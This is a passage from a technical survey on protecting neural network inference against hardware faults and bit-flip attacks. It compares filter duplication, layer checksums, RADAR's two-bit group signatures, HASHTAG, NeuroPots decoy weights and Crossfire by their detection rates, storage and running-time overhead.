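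In YOLO, vulnerability fell before each pooling layer and rose again after it. A pooling layer keeps only the largest of every four values, so it discards many errors. To decide which layers to leave unduplicated, Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues calculated for each layer

number of instructions / (running time × vulnerability factor).

The number of instructions represents the overhead of duplicating the layer, and the running time represents the chance that a fault occurs in it. Layers with high values are poor candidates for duplication. Leaving enough of them unduplicated to miss 10% of the errors reduces the overhead to 57%, and missing 20% reduces it to 45%. These YOLO figures are calculated from the injection results, since the validation experiment covered only the histogram program.

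### Why feature maps

A convolutional layer may compute hundreds of feature maps, and an error in some of them matters far more than in others. In *Optimizing Selective Protection for CNN Resilience* (2021), Mahmoud, Hari and colleagues developed the approach of *HarDNN*, which duplicates individual maps. They also considered duplicating single output values, but they wanted to measure the vulnerability of every unit by experiment, and there are too many values for that. ResNet-50 computes 11.1 million of them per image, in 26,560 feature maps and 53 convolutional layers.

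Another reason for ranking feature maps instead of single output values was that objects appear at different positions in different images. If a car is further to the left, different output values respond to it, but they belong to the same feature map. A ranking of maps should therefore hold better for new images than a ranking of single values. Results for maps can also be added up to give results for layers and whole networks.

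Mahmoud and colleagues define the vulnerability of a map as a product of two probabilities:

V(map) = P(a fault starts in the map) × P(a fault in the map changes the answer).

They assume that faults start in the arithmetic and are equally likely in every multiply-accumulate operation. The first factor is then the map's share of all the operations in the network, which follows from the layer sizes. The network's vulnerability is the sum over all its maps.

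### Measuring the change in loss

To estimate the second factor, the researchers repeatedly ran an image through the network, flipped a random bit of a random value in the map, and looked at the result. The obvious measure, the fraction of flips that change the predicted class, averages less than 1%, so most experiments reveal nothing about the difference between two fairly robust maps.

Mahmoud and colleagues therefore measured how much each flip changed the network's loss, which for a classifier is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct class. The score of a map is the average absolute change over N injections:

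ΔLoss = (1/N) · Σ |L_clean − L_i|

Suppose a network correctly labels a picture as a car with a probability of 83%, for a loss of 0.18. One fault reduces the probability to 58%. The answer is still "car", so a count of wrong answers would not include this fault, but the loss rises to 0.54, so the fault contributes 0.36 to the average. Another fault reduces the probability to 11%, the network answers "truck", and the fault contributes 2.03.

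They tested the measure on seven ImageNet classifiers with activations rounded to 8 bits. As a reference, they counted wrong answers over 12,288 injections per map, 855 million injections in all. To come within 1% of this reference, counting wrong answers took an average of 2,382 injections per map, whereas ΔLoss took 738, or 3.2 times fewer. For ResNet-50, the numbers were 3,584 and 384, or about 95 million and 10 million injections for the whole network. For ShuffleNet, a small network for phones, ΔLoss took only 1.3 times fewer injections. For VGG19, neither measure came closer than 2.5% to the reference, which the researchers attribute to the network's large maps.

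They also tried six faster methods that need no injections, such as ones based on the size of activations or gradients, but none ranked the feature maps accurately enough.

The ranking hardly depended on the kind of random fault. On AlexNet, Mahmoud and colleagues compared single bit flips with random 8-bit values and random floating-point values. The network's total vulnerability varied by a factor of 2.5, but each feature map's share stayed nearly the same.

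### Duplicating filters

Mahmoud and colleagues protect a feature map by adding a copy of its filter to the layer. The layer then computes the map twice, and the program compares the two results and drops the duplicate before the next layer. The comparison can run while the next layer is computing, so it doesn't have to delay the network. A mismatch triggers a response such as running the image again. Two correct copies are always equal, so the check raises no false alarms.

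The method protects feature maps, starting with the most vulnerable, until it reaches a target coverage, the share of answer-changing faults that it detects. On average, 90% coverage required 62% more multiply-accumulate operations, though SqueezeNet, a very compact classifier, required only 29% more. This agrees with the claim in *HarDNN* that 30% more computing makes SqueezeNet ten times as resilient, because detecting 90% of the harmful faults leaves a tenth of them undetected. MobileNet reached almost 98% coverage with 64% more operations.

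If vulnerability were spread evenly over the operations, 90% coverage would require 90% more operations. Choosing the maps by experiment saves about a third of that extra work on the average network and two thirds on SqueezeNet. Mahmoud and colleagues ranked the maps using 40,000 images, then tested the result on 10,000 other images with 10 million new injections per network. The measured coverage was close to the prediction.

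The ranking could probably reduce the number of added operations further. A map's vulnerability is its share of the operations multiplied by the chance that a fault in it changes the answer. Duplicating the map adds that same share of operations, so the coverage gained per added operation depends only on the chance that a fault changes the answer. Suppose a large map has 2% of the operations and 1% of its faults change the answer, while two small maps have 0.5% of the operations each and 3% of their faults do. The large map ranks first, with a vulnerability of 0.0002 compared with 0.00015 for each small map. But duplicating both small maps would cover a total vulnerability of 0.0003 with half as many added operations.

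### Rerunning uncertain answers

Duplicating filters adds the same work for every image, but some images are much more sensitive to faults than others. If a network gives "car" 51% and "truck" 48%, a small error can reverse the order. Mahmoud and colleagues injected 1,000 faults per image and compared the number of wrong answers with the margin between the two highest probabilities. On AlexNet the rank correlation was −0.93, where −1 would mean that a smaller margin always went with more wrong answers. When the margin was below 0.01, an average of 11.9% of faults changed the answer.

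Running an image again only if the margin is below a threshold, and comparing the two answers, gave 90% coverage with 17% more computation on average, and 9% more for ResNet-50. Using the highest probability instead of the margin would have taken 31% more on average.

The overhead depends on the images, however. If a camera suddenly delivers unfamiliar scenes, nearly all of them could have low margins, and the overhead would approach 100%. A system with a fixed deadline for each image has to reserve time for a rerun anyway, so the average overhead matters less than the worst case. The check can also miss faults, because it relies on the output available at run time, which may itself be corrupted. A fault that makes the network confidently wrong leaves a large margin and causes no rerun.

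Either method alone is inefficient at covering the last few percent of faults, needing close to 100% more computation for close to 100% coverage. Combining them is more efficient. Reruns handle the uncertain images, and duplicated filters protect the feature maps that matter most for the rest. On the validation images, the combination detected 99.78% of answer-changing faults with 48% more operations on average. ResNet-50 needed the fewest extra operations, about 21%.

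### More operations in little more time

Mahmoud and colleagues also ran the networks on a Jetson Xavier, an embedded board with a 512-core GPU, one image at a time. For ResNet-50, the combined method requires 20.8% more operations, but the measured running time rose by only 4.6%, partly because a GPU working on one image leaves many of its arithmetic units idle and the extra filters can use them. The YOLO measurements by Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues are consistent with this. Most layers took about the same time although their instruction counts varied greatly, and the one clear exception was a layer with enough instructions to occupy the whole GPU.

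The two percentages also differ because the 20.8% includes both duplicated filters and reruns, whereas the researchers timed a network with duplicated filters only. Reruns can't use idle units as easily, because a second run starts after the first has finished. If 9% of images needed a rerun, the total increase in running time would be about 14%. The increase could not exceed about 26%, the result if reruns made up practically all of the extra operations.

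The same caution applies to the averages over all seven networks, which were 1.6% on the board's GPU and 7.7% on its CPU. A larger batch of images would also leave fewer idle units for the duplicates. Extra operations use energy even when they take no extra time.

### Comparing layers and networks

Mahmoud and colleagues added up the scores of the feature maps to check whether whole layers would have been a good enough unit. On average, less than a third of the maps accounted for more than 76% of the vulnerability, and these maps were spread over many layers. Duplicating whole layers would therefore repeat a lot of computation that hardly needs protection. Early layers were generally more vulnerable than late ones, because an error there passes through more of the network.

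The differences between networks were larger. The score for AlexNet was 164 times that of ResNet-50, which does the same task more accurately. The scores are in arbitrary units because they are based on changes in loss, but they can still guide the choice of a network. Suppose a system can tolerate a score of 7.0 × 10⁻⁵. ResNet-50, MobileNet and ShuffleNet are below this without protection. SqueezeNet, at 9.54 × 10⁻⁵, would need 27% protection coverage, GoogleNet 55% and AlexNet almost 99%. A designer who is free to choose the network may use fewer resources by picking a more resilient one than by duplicating parts of a vulnerable one.

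All of these results assume that a fault changes one output value. Esposito, Guerrero-Balaguera and colleagues argue in *Comparing Application-Level Hardening Techniques for Neural Networks on GPUs* (2025) that such tests can be too optimistic. GPUs divide large matrix multiplications into tiles, and a faulty core corrupts the tiles it works on, so many values can be wrong at once. They compared five techniques, including a fine-grained form of triplication, on five small networks, using fault models closer to the hardware. Methods that limit the range of activations gave the best results, and added at most 3.52% to the running time in one version and 7.54% in the other, Ranger. But Ranger had failed against deliberate flips in biases, so a good result on random faults is weak evidence of protection against attacks.

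### One feature map that sums the others

Convolution is linear, which makes a much cheaper check possible. If a filter's weights are the sum of the weights of two other filters, its feature map is the sum of their maps. Jung, So and colleagues (2024), in *Maintaining Sanity*, build on a 2019 method called Sanity-Check, which adds one filter to every layer. Each weight of this filter is the negative sum of the weights at the same position in all the other filters, and its bias is the negative sum of their biases. For any input x, the outputs of n filters and the extra one then add up to zero:

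(w₁ + w₂ + … + w_n + w_s) · x + (b₁ + b₂ + … + b_n + b_s) = 0

A different total means that a weight, a bias or a calculation in the layer is wrong. The check needs one extra filter, which means 1.6% more multiply-accumulate operations for a layer with 64 filters, plus the additions needed for the total. It has to come before the activation function because that function is not linear.

Jung and colleagues tested this check on four networks with 32-bit floating-point weights. For each network, they collected 1,000 faults in weights or biases and 1,000 faults in layer inputs, all of which changed the network's answer. They compared the checksum with two forms of triplication. One processes the input three times with the same weights, and the other also keeps three copies of the weights.

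| Protection | Faults in weights and biases caught | Faults in layer inputs caught | Extra running time | Extra parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One checksum filter per layer | 99.6–100% | 86.2–98.4% | 5–42% | 0.04–1.27% |
| Three runs, shared weights | 0% | 100% | 107–192% | 0% |
| Three runs, separate weights | 100% | 100% | 159–207% | 200% |
| *Maintaining Sanity* | 99.6–99.9% | 99.6–99.9% | 123–144% | 0.53–9.09% |

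The 42% is for LeNet-5, a tiny network that recognises handwritten digits. On AlexNet, ResNet-18 and VGG16, the checksum added only 5% to 7%. Floating-point rounding keeps the total from being exactly zero, so the program has to allow some tolerance, and the checksum missed a few weight faults as a result. The researchers injected faults only into exponent bits, where they cause large errors, so the coverage figures don't apply to small errors.

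The results for layer inputs probably overstate how well the checksum detects faults. If an input value is already wrong when the layer reads it, every filter uses the same wrong value and the outputs should still add up to zero. The check may have caught most of these faults only because a flipped exponent bit creates huge numbers, whose rounding errors are larger than the check allows. Sums in integer networks have no such rounding errors, so a plain checksum should miss these faults in those networks.

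*Maintaining Sanity* extends the checksum to repair faults by adding sums over subsets of the feature maps, chosen as in a Hamming code. With seven maps, for example, one extra filter sums maps 1, 3, 5 and 7, another sums 2, 3, 6 and 7, and another sums 4, 5, 6 and 7. If the last two sums are wrong and the first is right, the fault must be in map 6. Subtracting the other maps from the overall sum recovers the correct map 6, and doing the same with the stored weights restores the damaged filter. A layer with 64 filters needs eight extra filters.

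To catch errors in the inputs, *Maintaining Sanity* also processes every image twice and returns to a saved intermediate result if the two runs differ. The second run accounts for most of the method's overhead, which averages 135%. The 72% in the abstract is this overhead divided by the 187% for full triplication.

### Checksums on microcontrollers

Checking a convolution can take less computation than running an extra filter. To get the sum of a feature map's values, a program can multiply each weight by the sum of the inputs it is applied to, then add the products. It can therefore sum the inputs first and multiply those sums by the summed filter just once. In the example layer, with 64 filters, 64 input planes and maps of 56 × 56 values, the extra filter would take 1.8 million multiply-accumulate operations. The shorter check takes 576, plus roughly 400,000 additions to sum the inputs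 and outputs, which is about 0.35% of the layer's work. It compares only one total for the whole layer, so it can't locate an error.

*Efficient Software-Implemented HW Fault Tolerance for TinyML Inference in Safety-critical Applications* (Sharif, Mueller-Gritschneder and colleagues, 2023) applies this check to small 8-bit networks on a simulated microcontroller. The processor has no idle parallel units, so every extra instruction takes time. For the convolution layers alone, the checksum increased the number of instructions by 3.4% to 4.7%. The remaining wrong outputs all came from the steps after the convolution, which add biases, round the sums back to 8 bits and apply the activation function. These steps aren't linear as a whole, so the researchers duplicated them.

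Fully connected layers need a different form of the check. Such a layer multiplies a matrix W with m rows and n columns by an input vector d. Sharif and colleagues use the identity

vᵀ(Wd) = (vᵀW)d,

in which v is a fixed vector of m numbers. The device stores vᵀW in advance, so checking takes only m + n extra multiply-accumulate operations. With 128 rows and 128 columns, that is 256 operations compared with 16,384 for the layer itself. An older version of the method also checks a second identity, which for a single input vector amounts to repeating the whole multiplication.

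For complete networks, the overhead was 10.5% to 24.6%, compared with 17% to 136% for the earlier combination of checksums and duplicated instructions. Sharif and colleagues flipped random bits in the processor's registers in 200,000 runs for each version of each network. Protection reduced the share of faults that changed the output unnoticed from between 13.7% and 35.5% to less than 0.2%. A lighter version had an overhead of 5.9% to 12.6% and let through more small output errors, but almost no additional wrong classifications. Extra memory use stayed below 5%.

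These overheads cover every layer, so the checksums in both studies use fewer operations than duplicating selected filters and check every feature map. Duplication is still simpler, because it works the same way for linear and non-linear steps and needs no allowance for rounding.

### Tripling the maps that matter most

Detecting a permanent fault is of limited use, because a rerun on the same circuit gives the same wrong result. *FAT* (Zahid, Gambardella and colleagues, 2020) studies reconfigurable chips on which a broken unit can leave a whole feature map stuck at one value for every input. The networks it tests use one to four bits per weight or activation. In a one-bit network for CIFAR-10, a single stuck map reduced accuracy from 84.57% to 50.83% in the worst case. No single stuck map in the last convolutional layers reduced accuracy by more than about two percentage points.

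An engineer can triple the circuits for the feature maps whose faults cause the most errors, and take a majority vote of their outputs. The number of maps that need tripling depends on how the network was trained. Zahid and colleagues randomly fixed whole feature maps at wrong values during training, in one layer at a time, so that the networks learned not to rely on any single map. To guarantee a classification error of at most 13.84% in a two-bit network with any one map stuck, an engineer would have to triple 278 maps after ordinary training, but only two after fault-aware training. Fault-aware training took no longer than ordinary training, and it slightly raised accuracy without faults in most cases.

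Dropout, a common technique that sets random maps to zero during training, worked about as well against stuck maps. It did worse than training with the exact fault when that fault affected the same position in all maps at once. The protection therefore depends on how closely the faults in training resemble those in service.

### Altered weights and informed attackers

All these experiments use random faults, and most of them place the faults in the computation. But if both runs read an altered weight from the same place in memory, they do the same wrong calculation and agree on the result. In the table, three runs with shared weights caught none of the weight faults, while three runs with separate weights caught all of them. Rerunning uncertain images misses these faults for the same reason, however low its threshold.

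Duplicated filters are better at detecting corrupted weights, provided that each copy has its own weights in memory. Mahmoud and colleagues seem to meet this condition, since they add the duplicates to the layer as extra filters. A bit flip in one copy then causes a mismatch that persists when the program repeats the calculation, which distinguishes it from a soft error. However, two copies aren't enough to tell which one is intact. The program can't detect the damage if it saves memory by having both calculations read the same stored filter, or if it copies the filter after the damage occurs.

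None of these studies tested an attacker who knows which maps have a duplicate. Judging from the designs, such an attacker could keep the two copies equal by flipping the same bit in both. This is hard under Rowhammer. If the chance of finding a suitable page for one exact position is 0.26%, as Abumandour and colleagues calculated, the chance for two independent positions is about 1 in 150,000.

An attacker can damage a filter far more easily if it has no duplicate. In SqueezeNet, 90% coverage leaves 71% of the operations unduplicated. The 90% applies to random faults, not to flips that an attacker places in the unduplicated maps. The ranking also weights each map by its share of the operations, because random faults are more likely to hit a larger map. An attacker chooses the location, so a small map in which errors do great damage can rank low and still be an excellent target.

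Mahmoud and colleagues also changed one output value at a time, but an altered weight or bias affects a whole feature map for every image. The stuck maps that Zahid and colleagues tested are closer to this kind of damage. Their fault-aware training might therefore make some attacks harder, but they tested only one stuck map at a time, and an attacker can damage several.

Checksums over all the maps of a layer leave an attacker no unprotected map to target. They also catch altered weights, as long as the checksum filter comes from the clean network. But an attacker can easily evade a plain sum with changes that cancel. For example, a top-bit flip could raise a weight in one filter by 128 steps, and another could lower the weight at the same position in a second filter by the same amount. The check would then pass for every input, although two feature maps were badly wrong. A Rowhammer attack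 would need two suitable memory cells, one that flips in each direction, but a layer with 64 filters offers many pairs to try.

The rules Sharif and colleagues give for choosing the vector v concern accidental errors, but a defender could also pick random entries and keep them secret to guard against deliberate changes. The two opposite changes cancel in a plain sum, where every entry of v is 1. With random entries, they would cancel only if the two filters happened to have the same entry. Both v and the weighted sums would have to stay on the chip, because an attacker who can read the weights and the sums can calculate v. For the example layer, the sums would take up about 2.3 KB (576 numbers at four bytes each), compared with 36.9 KB for the weights.

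## Signatures for small groups of weights

When a check on a whole layer fails, any of the layer's weights could be wrong. RADAR, which Li and colleagues presented in 2021, keeps a two-bit signature for every small group of weights, so a mismatch narrows the damage to at most a few hundred weights. The program can set only those weights to zero and keep running. Later papers often compare their methods with RADAR.

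### Two bits from a sum

RADAR adds up the 8-bit weights in a group and keeps two bits of the total M:

S_A = ⌊M/256⌋ mod 2

S_B = ⌊M/128⌋ mod 2

The half-brackets mean rounding down, and "mod 2" means the remainder after division by 2. In binary, S_A and S_B are the bits of M worth 256 and 128, so a processor gets them by discarding the other bits. The program checks the signatures whenever weights arrive from main memory.

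Flipping a weight's top bit changes M by 128, which always changes S_B. Two such flips in the same direction change M by 256, which changes S_A but not S_B. Two flips in opposite directions cancel, so neither S_A nor S_B changes.

A group with the weights 10, −5, 20 and 3 has a sum of 28, so both signature bits are 0. If an attacker flips the top bit of 10, that weight becomes −118 and the sum becomes −100. Both signature bits are now 1, so the check detects the change. If the attacker also flips the top bit of −5, that weight becomes 123 and the sum returns to 28, so the check passes even though two of the four weights are off by 128.

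Flips in lower bits change the sum by less, so they change the signature only if M crosses a multiple of 128. That happens about half the time for the second-highest bit, which is worth 64 steps, and about once in 128 times for the lowest bit. Li and colleagues accepted this weakness because progressive bit search tends to select the top bit. All 1,000 flips they recorded on ResNet-20 were in the top bit.

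### Secret signs and scattered groups

RADAR masks the sum to make it harder to choose flips that cancel. A secret key determines whether the program adds or subtracts each weight. If the key makes the program subtract the second weight in the example, the clean sum is 10 + 5 + 20 + 3 = 38. After both flips, the sum is −118 − 123 + 20 + 3 = −218, which changes S_A from 0 to 1, so the check now detects the pair.

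Masking makes it hard to predict which pairs of flips cancel, but it doesn't make cancellation rarer. Two flips in the same direction, which a plain sum always catches, now cancel if the two weights have opposite signs in the mask. With random signs, half of all pairs within a group go undetected, whatever their directions.

Masking can even be a disadvantage against an ordinary attack. On ResNet-18, 897 of the 913 top-bit flips changed a 1 to a 0. If the directions of the flips are independent, only about 3% of pairs are opposite and cancel, so a plain sum would miss far fewer pairs than a masked one. On ResNet-20 the directions were more mixed, and a plain sum would miss about 44% of pairs. The mask mainly helps against an attacker who deliberately picks flips that cancel.

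The key has only 16 bits per layer, so the same pattern of signs presumably repeats 32 times in a group of 512 weights. Two weights 16 places apart in the group would then always have the same sign. An attacker who knew the grouping could flip their top bits in opposite directions without knowing the key.

The grouping therefore also has to be hard to guess. RADAR interleaves the weights, forming each group from weights a fixed distance apart instead of from neighbours. With 128 weights and a distance of 8, the first group contains weights 0, 8, 16 and so on up to 120. Li and colleagues set the distance equal to the group size and added an offset of 3. They suggest keeping the distance secret and varying it between layers. The secret is fairly weak, because a single distance has few plausible values.

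Interleaving also helps against attackers who know nothing about the defence, because it separates flips that fall close together. Li and colleagues ran 100 attacks of ten flips each. On ResNet-20 without interleaving, RADAR detected nearly all ten flips with the smallest groups but only about seven with groups of 64. On ResNet-18 with interleaving, it detected about 9.5 of the ten even with large groups.

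In a simulated layer of 512 weights with ten random top-bit flips, all ten went undetected in about one trial in 100,000 with groups of 32 weights, and one in a million with groups of 16. The second figure comes from a million trials, so it reflects about one missed attack.

Li and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows about the checksum but not the key or the interleaving. On ResNet-20, this attacker added ten flips to the original ten, chosen to cancel their effect on the checksum. Detection dropped sharply without interleaving, but with interleaving it stayed close to its level under the ordinary attack because the paired flips seldom landed in the same group.

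The attacker can instead avoid the top bit. On ResNet-20, about 30 flips of the second-highest bit did as much damage as ten flips of the top bit. The two-bit signature catches each of these flips about half the time, so it would almost certainly raise an alarm, but about 15 flips would remain after the repair. A third signature bit, ⌊M/64⌋ mod 2, catches every single flip of the second-highest bit. It increases storage by half, from 5.6 to 8.4 KB for ResNet-18.

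### Setting a damaged group to zero

RADAR's repair works because most weights are close to zero. On ResNet-20, 84% of the flips hit weights between −32 and 32, and on ResNet-18 more than 93% did. Flipping the top bit of such a weight gives it a magnitude of at least 96, so zero is much closer to the original value. In the example, the flip moves −5 by 128 steps, while setting the weight to zero leaves an error of five.

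However, the repair also deletes the healthy weights in the group, so accuracy drops more when groups are large. The table gives the accuracy that Li and colleagues measured after ten flips and repair with interleaved groups. The storage for the group sizes they did not recommend follows from the formula in the first section.

| Network | Group size | Clean accuracy | After 10 flips | After repair | Signature storage |
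|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 8 | 90.2% | 18.0% | 81.1% | 8.2 KB |
| ResNet-20 | 16 | 90.2% | 18.0% | 78.0% | 4.1 KB |
| ResNet-20 | 32 | 90.2% | 18.0% | 61.3% | 2.1 KB |
| ResNet-18 | 128 | 69.8% | 0.18% | 66.3% | 22.3 KB |
| ResNet-18 | 256 | 69.8% | 0.18% | 65.0% | 11.1 KB |
| ResNet-18 | 512 | 69.8% | 0.18% | 60.7% | 5.6 KB |

The abstract of the RADAR paper gives the recovered accuracy of ResNet-18 as "above 69%", but the best results in the paper's table are 67.5% after five bit flips and 66.3% after ten.

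Ten groups of 512 make up only 0.04% of the weights in ResNet-18, yet the loss is nine percentage points. One reason is that the signatures miss some flips, which stay in the network. Another is that the first layers are small. The very first has 9,408 weights, so a single group of 512 is more than 5% of it.

Without interleaving, accuracy after repair was lower in most settings, for example 62.7% instead of 66.3% with groups of 128. Interleaving improves detection, which explains part of the difference, but the position of the zeros probably matters too. A group of 512 neighbouring weights can cover most of a filter with 576 weights, and setting it to zero nearly erases a feature map. If the 512 zeros are spread evenly over a layer with 64 filters, each filter loses about eight weights.

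Li and colleagues recommend groups of 512 weights for ResNet-18. Groups of 128 would recover another 5.6 percentage points of accuracy but need about 17 KB more storage, which is substantial for the processor they simulated, with its caches of 32 KB and 64 KB. A chip with several megabytes of on-chip memory could easily use the smaller groups. If the device has a clean copy of the network in permanent storage, it could reload just the 512 bytes of a failed group and use zeros only until they arrive.

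Zeroing fails when errors are spread over many groups. In *Rotated Robustness*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested RADAR with groups of 512 on four language models with 8-bit weights, flipping each bit at random with a probability of 3 in 10,000. They counted a model as failed if its perplexity rose above 100. The models failed in 0.1% to 3.4% of 1,000 trials without protection, but all four failed in every trial with RADAR.

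The signature formula explains this result. At that error rate, a group of 512 weights has about 1.2 flips on average, and roughly a quarter of all groups should end up with a different signature. RADAR then zeroes about a quarter of the model's weights to remove errors that the model would usually have tolerated. It would avoid this if it reloaded the full model whenever the number of groups to zero exceeded a limit.

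The results against progressive bit search were less one-sided. Eight unprotected language models exceeded a perplexity of 100 after 2 to 18 bit flips. Liu and Chen found that RADAR gave several of them stronger protection early in the attack, but all eight still exceeded that perplexity within 100 flips.

### Running time and the comparison with CRC

The RADAR paper gives two figures for the added running time on ResNet-18, "<1%" in the abstract and "<2%" in the conclusion. Without interleaving, adding up the weights and comparing the signatures takes 0.58% more time on ResNet-18 and 3.56% on ResNet-20. Interleaving raises the overhead to 1.83% and 5.27%. The abstract's figure therefore applies only without interleaving, although the paper partly credits interleaving for its high detection rate. On ResNet-18, collecting the scattered weights of the interleaved groups takes about twice as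 long as the rest of the check.

Li and colleagues compared RADAR with a cyclic redundancy check (CRC), a standard test for errors in stored or transmitted data. A CRC treats the data as one binary number, divides it by a fixed number using arithmetic without carries, and keeps the remainder.

| Network and group size | Check | Bits per group | Storage | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, groups of 8 | CRC | 7 | 28.7 KB | 17.9 ms (27%) |
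| ResNet-20, groups of 8 | RADAR | 2 | 8.2 KB | 3.5 ms (5.3%) |
| ResNet-18, groups of 512 | CRC | 13 | 36.4 KB | 317 ms (9.7%) |
| ResNet-18, groups of 512 | RADAR | 2 | 5.6 KB | 60 ms (1.8%) |

The CRC has higher overhead than RADAR, but at these lengths it detects any one or two wrong bits in a group. RADAR can miss flips in opposite directions and most flips in the lowest bits. Restricting the CRC to the top bits reduces its size to 10 bits per group, or 28.0 KB for ResNet-18, but saves only 2 milliseconds.

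However, a defender who repairs by zeroing may do better to use the storage for smaller groups. With the 36.4 KB that the CRC needs, RADAR could use groups of about 80 weights instead of 512 and zero far fewer healthy weights after each alarm. Smaller groups wouldn't help against an attacker who knows the groups and the key. A CRC without a key has a similar weakness, because an attacker who knows the divisor can look for three or more flips that leave the remainder unchanged.

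### Small groups against whole layers

The HASHTAG paper claims better detection than RADAR with less storage and a much shorter running time. For this comparison, Javaheripi and Koushanfar used the versions that hash 8 layers of ResNet-20 and 7 of ResNet-18.

| Network | Defence | Flips detected | Storage | Reported time overhead | Baseline per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | RADAR | 97.5% | 8.2 KB | 5.27% | 66.3 ms |
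| ResNet-20 | HASHTAG | 100% | 2.1 KB | 0.03% | 661.8 ms |
| ResNet-18 | RADAR | 96.2% | 5.6 KB | 1.83% | 3.27 s |
| ResNet-18 | HASHTAG | 100% | 1.8 KB | 0.01% | 20.9 s |

From these percentages, Javaheripi and Koushanfar conclude that HASHTAG is 175 to 183 times faster. But the percentages are relative to the network's running time on different machines. Li and colleagues simulated eight 1 GHz Cortex-M4F cores, which are designed for microcontrollers. Javaheripi and Koushanfar used the much more powerful Cortex-A57 on an embedded board, yet their software took 6 to 10 times as long per image, so the same added time is a smaller percentage. In milliseconds, HASHTAG adds about 0.2 for ResNet-20 and 2 for ResNet-18, compared with 3.5 and 60 for RADAR. That makes HASHTAG about 18 and 30 times faster, partly because it ran on a faster processor.

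HASHTAG also needs less storage partly because it checks only about a third of the layers in ResNet-18, while RADAR checks every layer. With a separate table for each layer, hashing all 21 layers would take 5,397 bytes, nearly as much as RADAR's 5,708. HASHTAG would keep a clear storage advantage at full coverage only if the layers shared one table, which would reduce the total to 277 bytes.

The detection rates of RADAR and HASHTAG aren't equivalent either, because Javaheripi and Koushanfar chose the number of layers to hash so that HASHTAG would catch every flip in their attacks. Unlike RADAR's signature, HASHTAG's byte catches any change to a single weight in a hashed layer, but it can't support a local repair. Setting the largest layer of ResNet-18 to zero would destroy the network, so this kind of repair needs a check on groups small enough for the network to do without.

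### Decoy weights with a clean copy

Restoring the exact weights without a full reload requires a clean copy that is quickly accessible. Copying the whole network doubles the storage. NeuroPots, by Liu and colleagues, makes about 0.5% of the weights especially attractive to an attacker, so it can keep a copy of only those weights.

The gradient for a weight is proportional to the activation that the weight multiplies. Liu and colleagues therefore choose some "honey neurons", multiply their activations by a factor γ, and divide their outgoing weights by γ. For example, a weight of 40 steps that multiplies an activation of 3 contributes 120 to the next layer. With γ = 2, the weight becomes 20 and the activation 6, so the contribution is still 120. But a top-bit flip, which moves the weight by 128 steps, now changes the contribution by 768 instead of 384. The gradient also doubles, so progressive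 bit search is more likely to select the weight.

Dividing the weights reduces their precision somewhat, because they must be rounded to whole steps again, and a small weight may become zero. The defender can instead retrain the network briefly to make the chosen neurons more active. In a convolutional layer, the method treats a whole feature map as a honey neuron.

The check then covers only the weights applied to these neurons' outputs. With one honey feature map and 3 × 3 filters, it sums nine weights in each filter. An accelerator can compute this sum with its ordinary multiply-accumulate units by setting the honey feature map to 1 and all other input planes to 0. If the sum is wrong, the program copies that filter's honey weights back from protected memory. Because the program compares the full sum, it detects a single flip in any bit position, but opposite flips in the same bit position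 of two weights can still cancel.

On ResNet-34, NeuroPots took 0.69 milliseconds for checking and repair, about 5% of the running time, and needed 99 KB, about 0.45% of the network's 22 MB. RADAR with groups of 512 would need about 11 KB and cover every weight, but it could only set damaged groups to zero. NeuroPots exactly repairs flips in honey weights but does not detect flips anywhere else.

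The defence depends on the attacker targeting the honey neurons, which serve as decoys. Liu and colleagues consider attackers who avoid bits with high gradients or neurons with high activations, and attackers who repeat the search on several samples of data and then avoid the neurons that keep attracting flips. The researchers make the decoys harder to identify by choosing them at random and keeping γ moderate, for example at 2. They don't consider online repair for an attacker who knows exactly where the decoys are, because such an attacker can bypass all of them.

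A defender can also try to make the other weights less sensitive. *Hessian-aware Training for Enhancing DNNs Resilience to Parameter Corruptions* (Pranto, Kim and colleagues, 2025) does this by penalising the curvature of the loss during training. Curvature measures how steeply the error rises as the weights move away from their trained values. Attackers then needed two to three times as many flips to do the same damage, and existing defences could protect fewer parameters for the same resilience. Sensitive weights remained common, though. In a small network for handwritten digits, the share of parameters in which a single flip reduced accuracy by more than a tenth fell from 48% to 39%.

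### Crossfire

A defence can also run one check per layer and look for the exact position of the altered weights only if that check fails. Crossfire (Kummer, Moustafa and colleagues, 2025) does this for graph neural networks, which process data made up of nodes and connections, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. Each layer combines each node's values with those of its neighbours and multiplies the result by a weight matrix.

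For each matrix, Crossfire stores a four-byte layer digest, computed with the cryptographic hash function BLAKE2b, and a two-byte hash of each row sum and each column sum. During normal operation, the program checks only the layer digest. If the digest no longer matches, the program compares the row and column hashes. A single damaged weight in row 3, column 5 changes the hashes of that row and column, which gives its position.

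When several weights are damaged, their positions become ambiguous. If the weights at row 3, column 5 and row 8, column 2 have changed, two rows and two columns fail the check. These rows and columns intersect at four weights, two of which are intact. Ten damaged weights in different rows and columns produce 100 intersections. This is probably one reason exact restoration becomes less likely as the number of flips grows.

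Crossfire sets the smallest 75% of the weights to zero before deployment, so that zeroing a weight later is often an exact repair. If an attacker flips a bit in one of these weights, zeroing it restores the original value, and if an intact weight at an intersection is already zero, zeroing it changes nothing. Crossfire also uses honey neurons, but it selects them by their gradients on a few unlabelled samples instead of at random, and it gives each neuron its own scaling factor.

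If the suspect weight belongs to a honey neuron, the program restores it from a clean copy. If its value lies outside the range found in the clean layer, the program clears its highest bits one at a time until it is back in range. If neither step makes the layer digest match, the program sets the weight to zero. A matching digest at the end confirms that the layer is the same as before the attack, though for accidental changes there is about a 1 in 4.3 billion chance that this is wrong. RADAR has no such check, so its user has to measure the accuracy again to find out how well the repair worked.

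Clearing bits restores some weights but not others. Suppose the clean weights of a layer lie between −50 and 60. A top-bit flip turns 5 into −123, and clearing the top bit gives 5 again. But the same flip turns −5 into 123, whose top bit is already 0. Crossfire clears the next bit, gets 59, and stops because 59 is within range. That is closer to −5 than 123 was, but still wrong. It would be more reliable to try each of the eight possible single-bit changes and compare the resulting row and column sums with the stored hashes. For a single damaged weight, this should find the right value almost every time.

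### Overhead and digest length

Crossfire's hashes for a matrix with n rows and m columns take up 4 + 2(n + m) bytes, while the weights take up n × m bytes. For a 100 × 100 matrix, the hashes take up 404 bytes, or 4% of the size of the weights, and for a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix they take up 4,004 bytes, or 0.4%. RADAR's overhead with groups of 16 is 1.6% for a matrix of any size, so Crossfire's hashes take less storage once a square matrix has more than about 256 rows.

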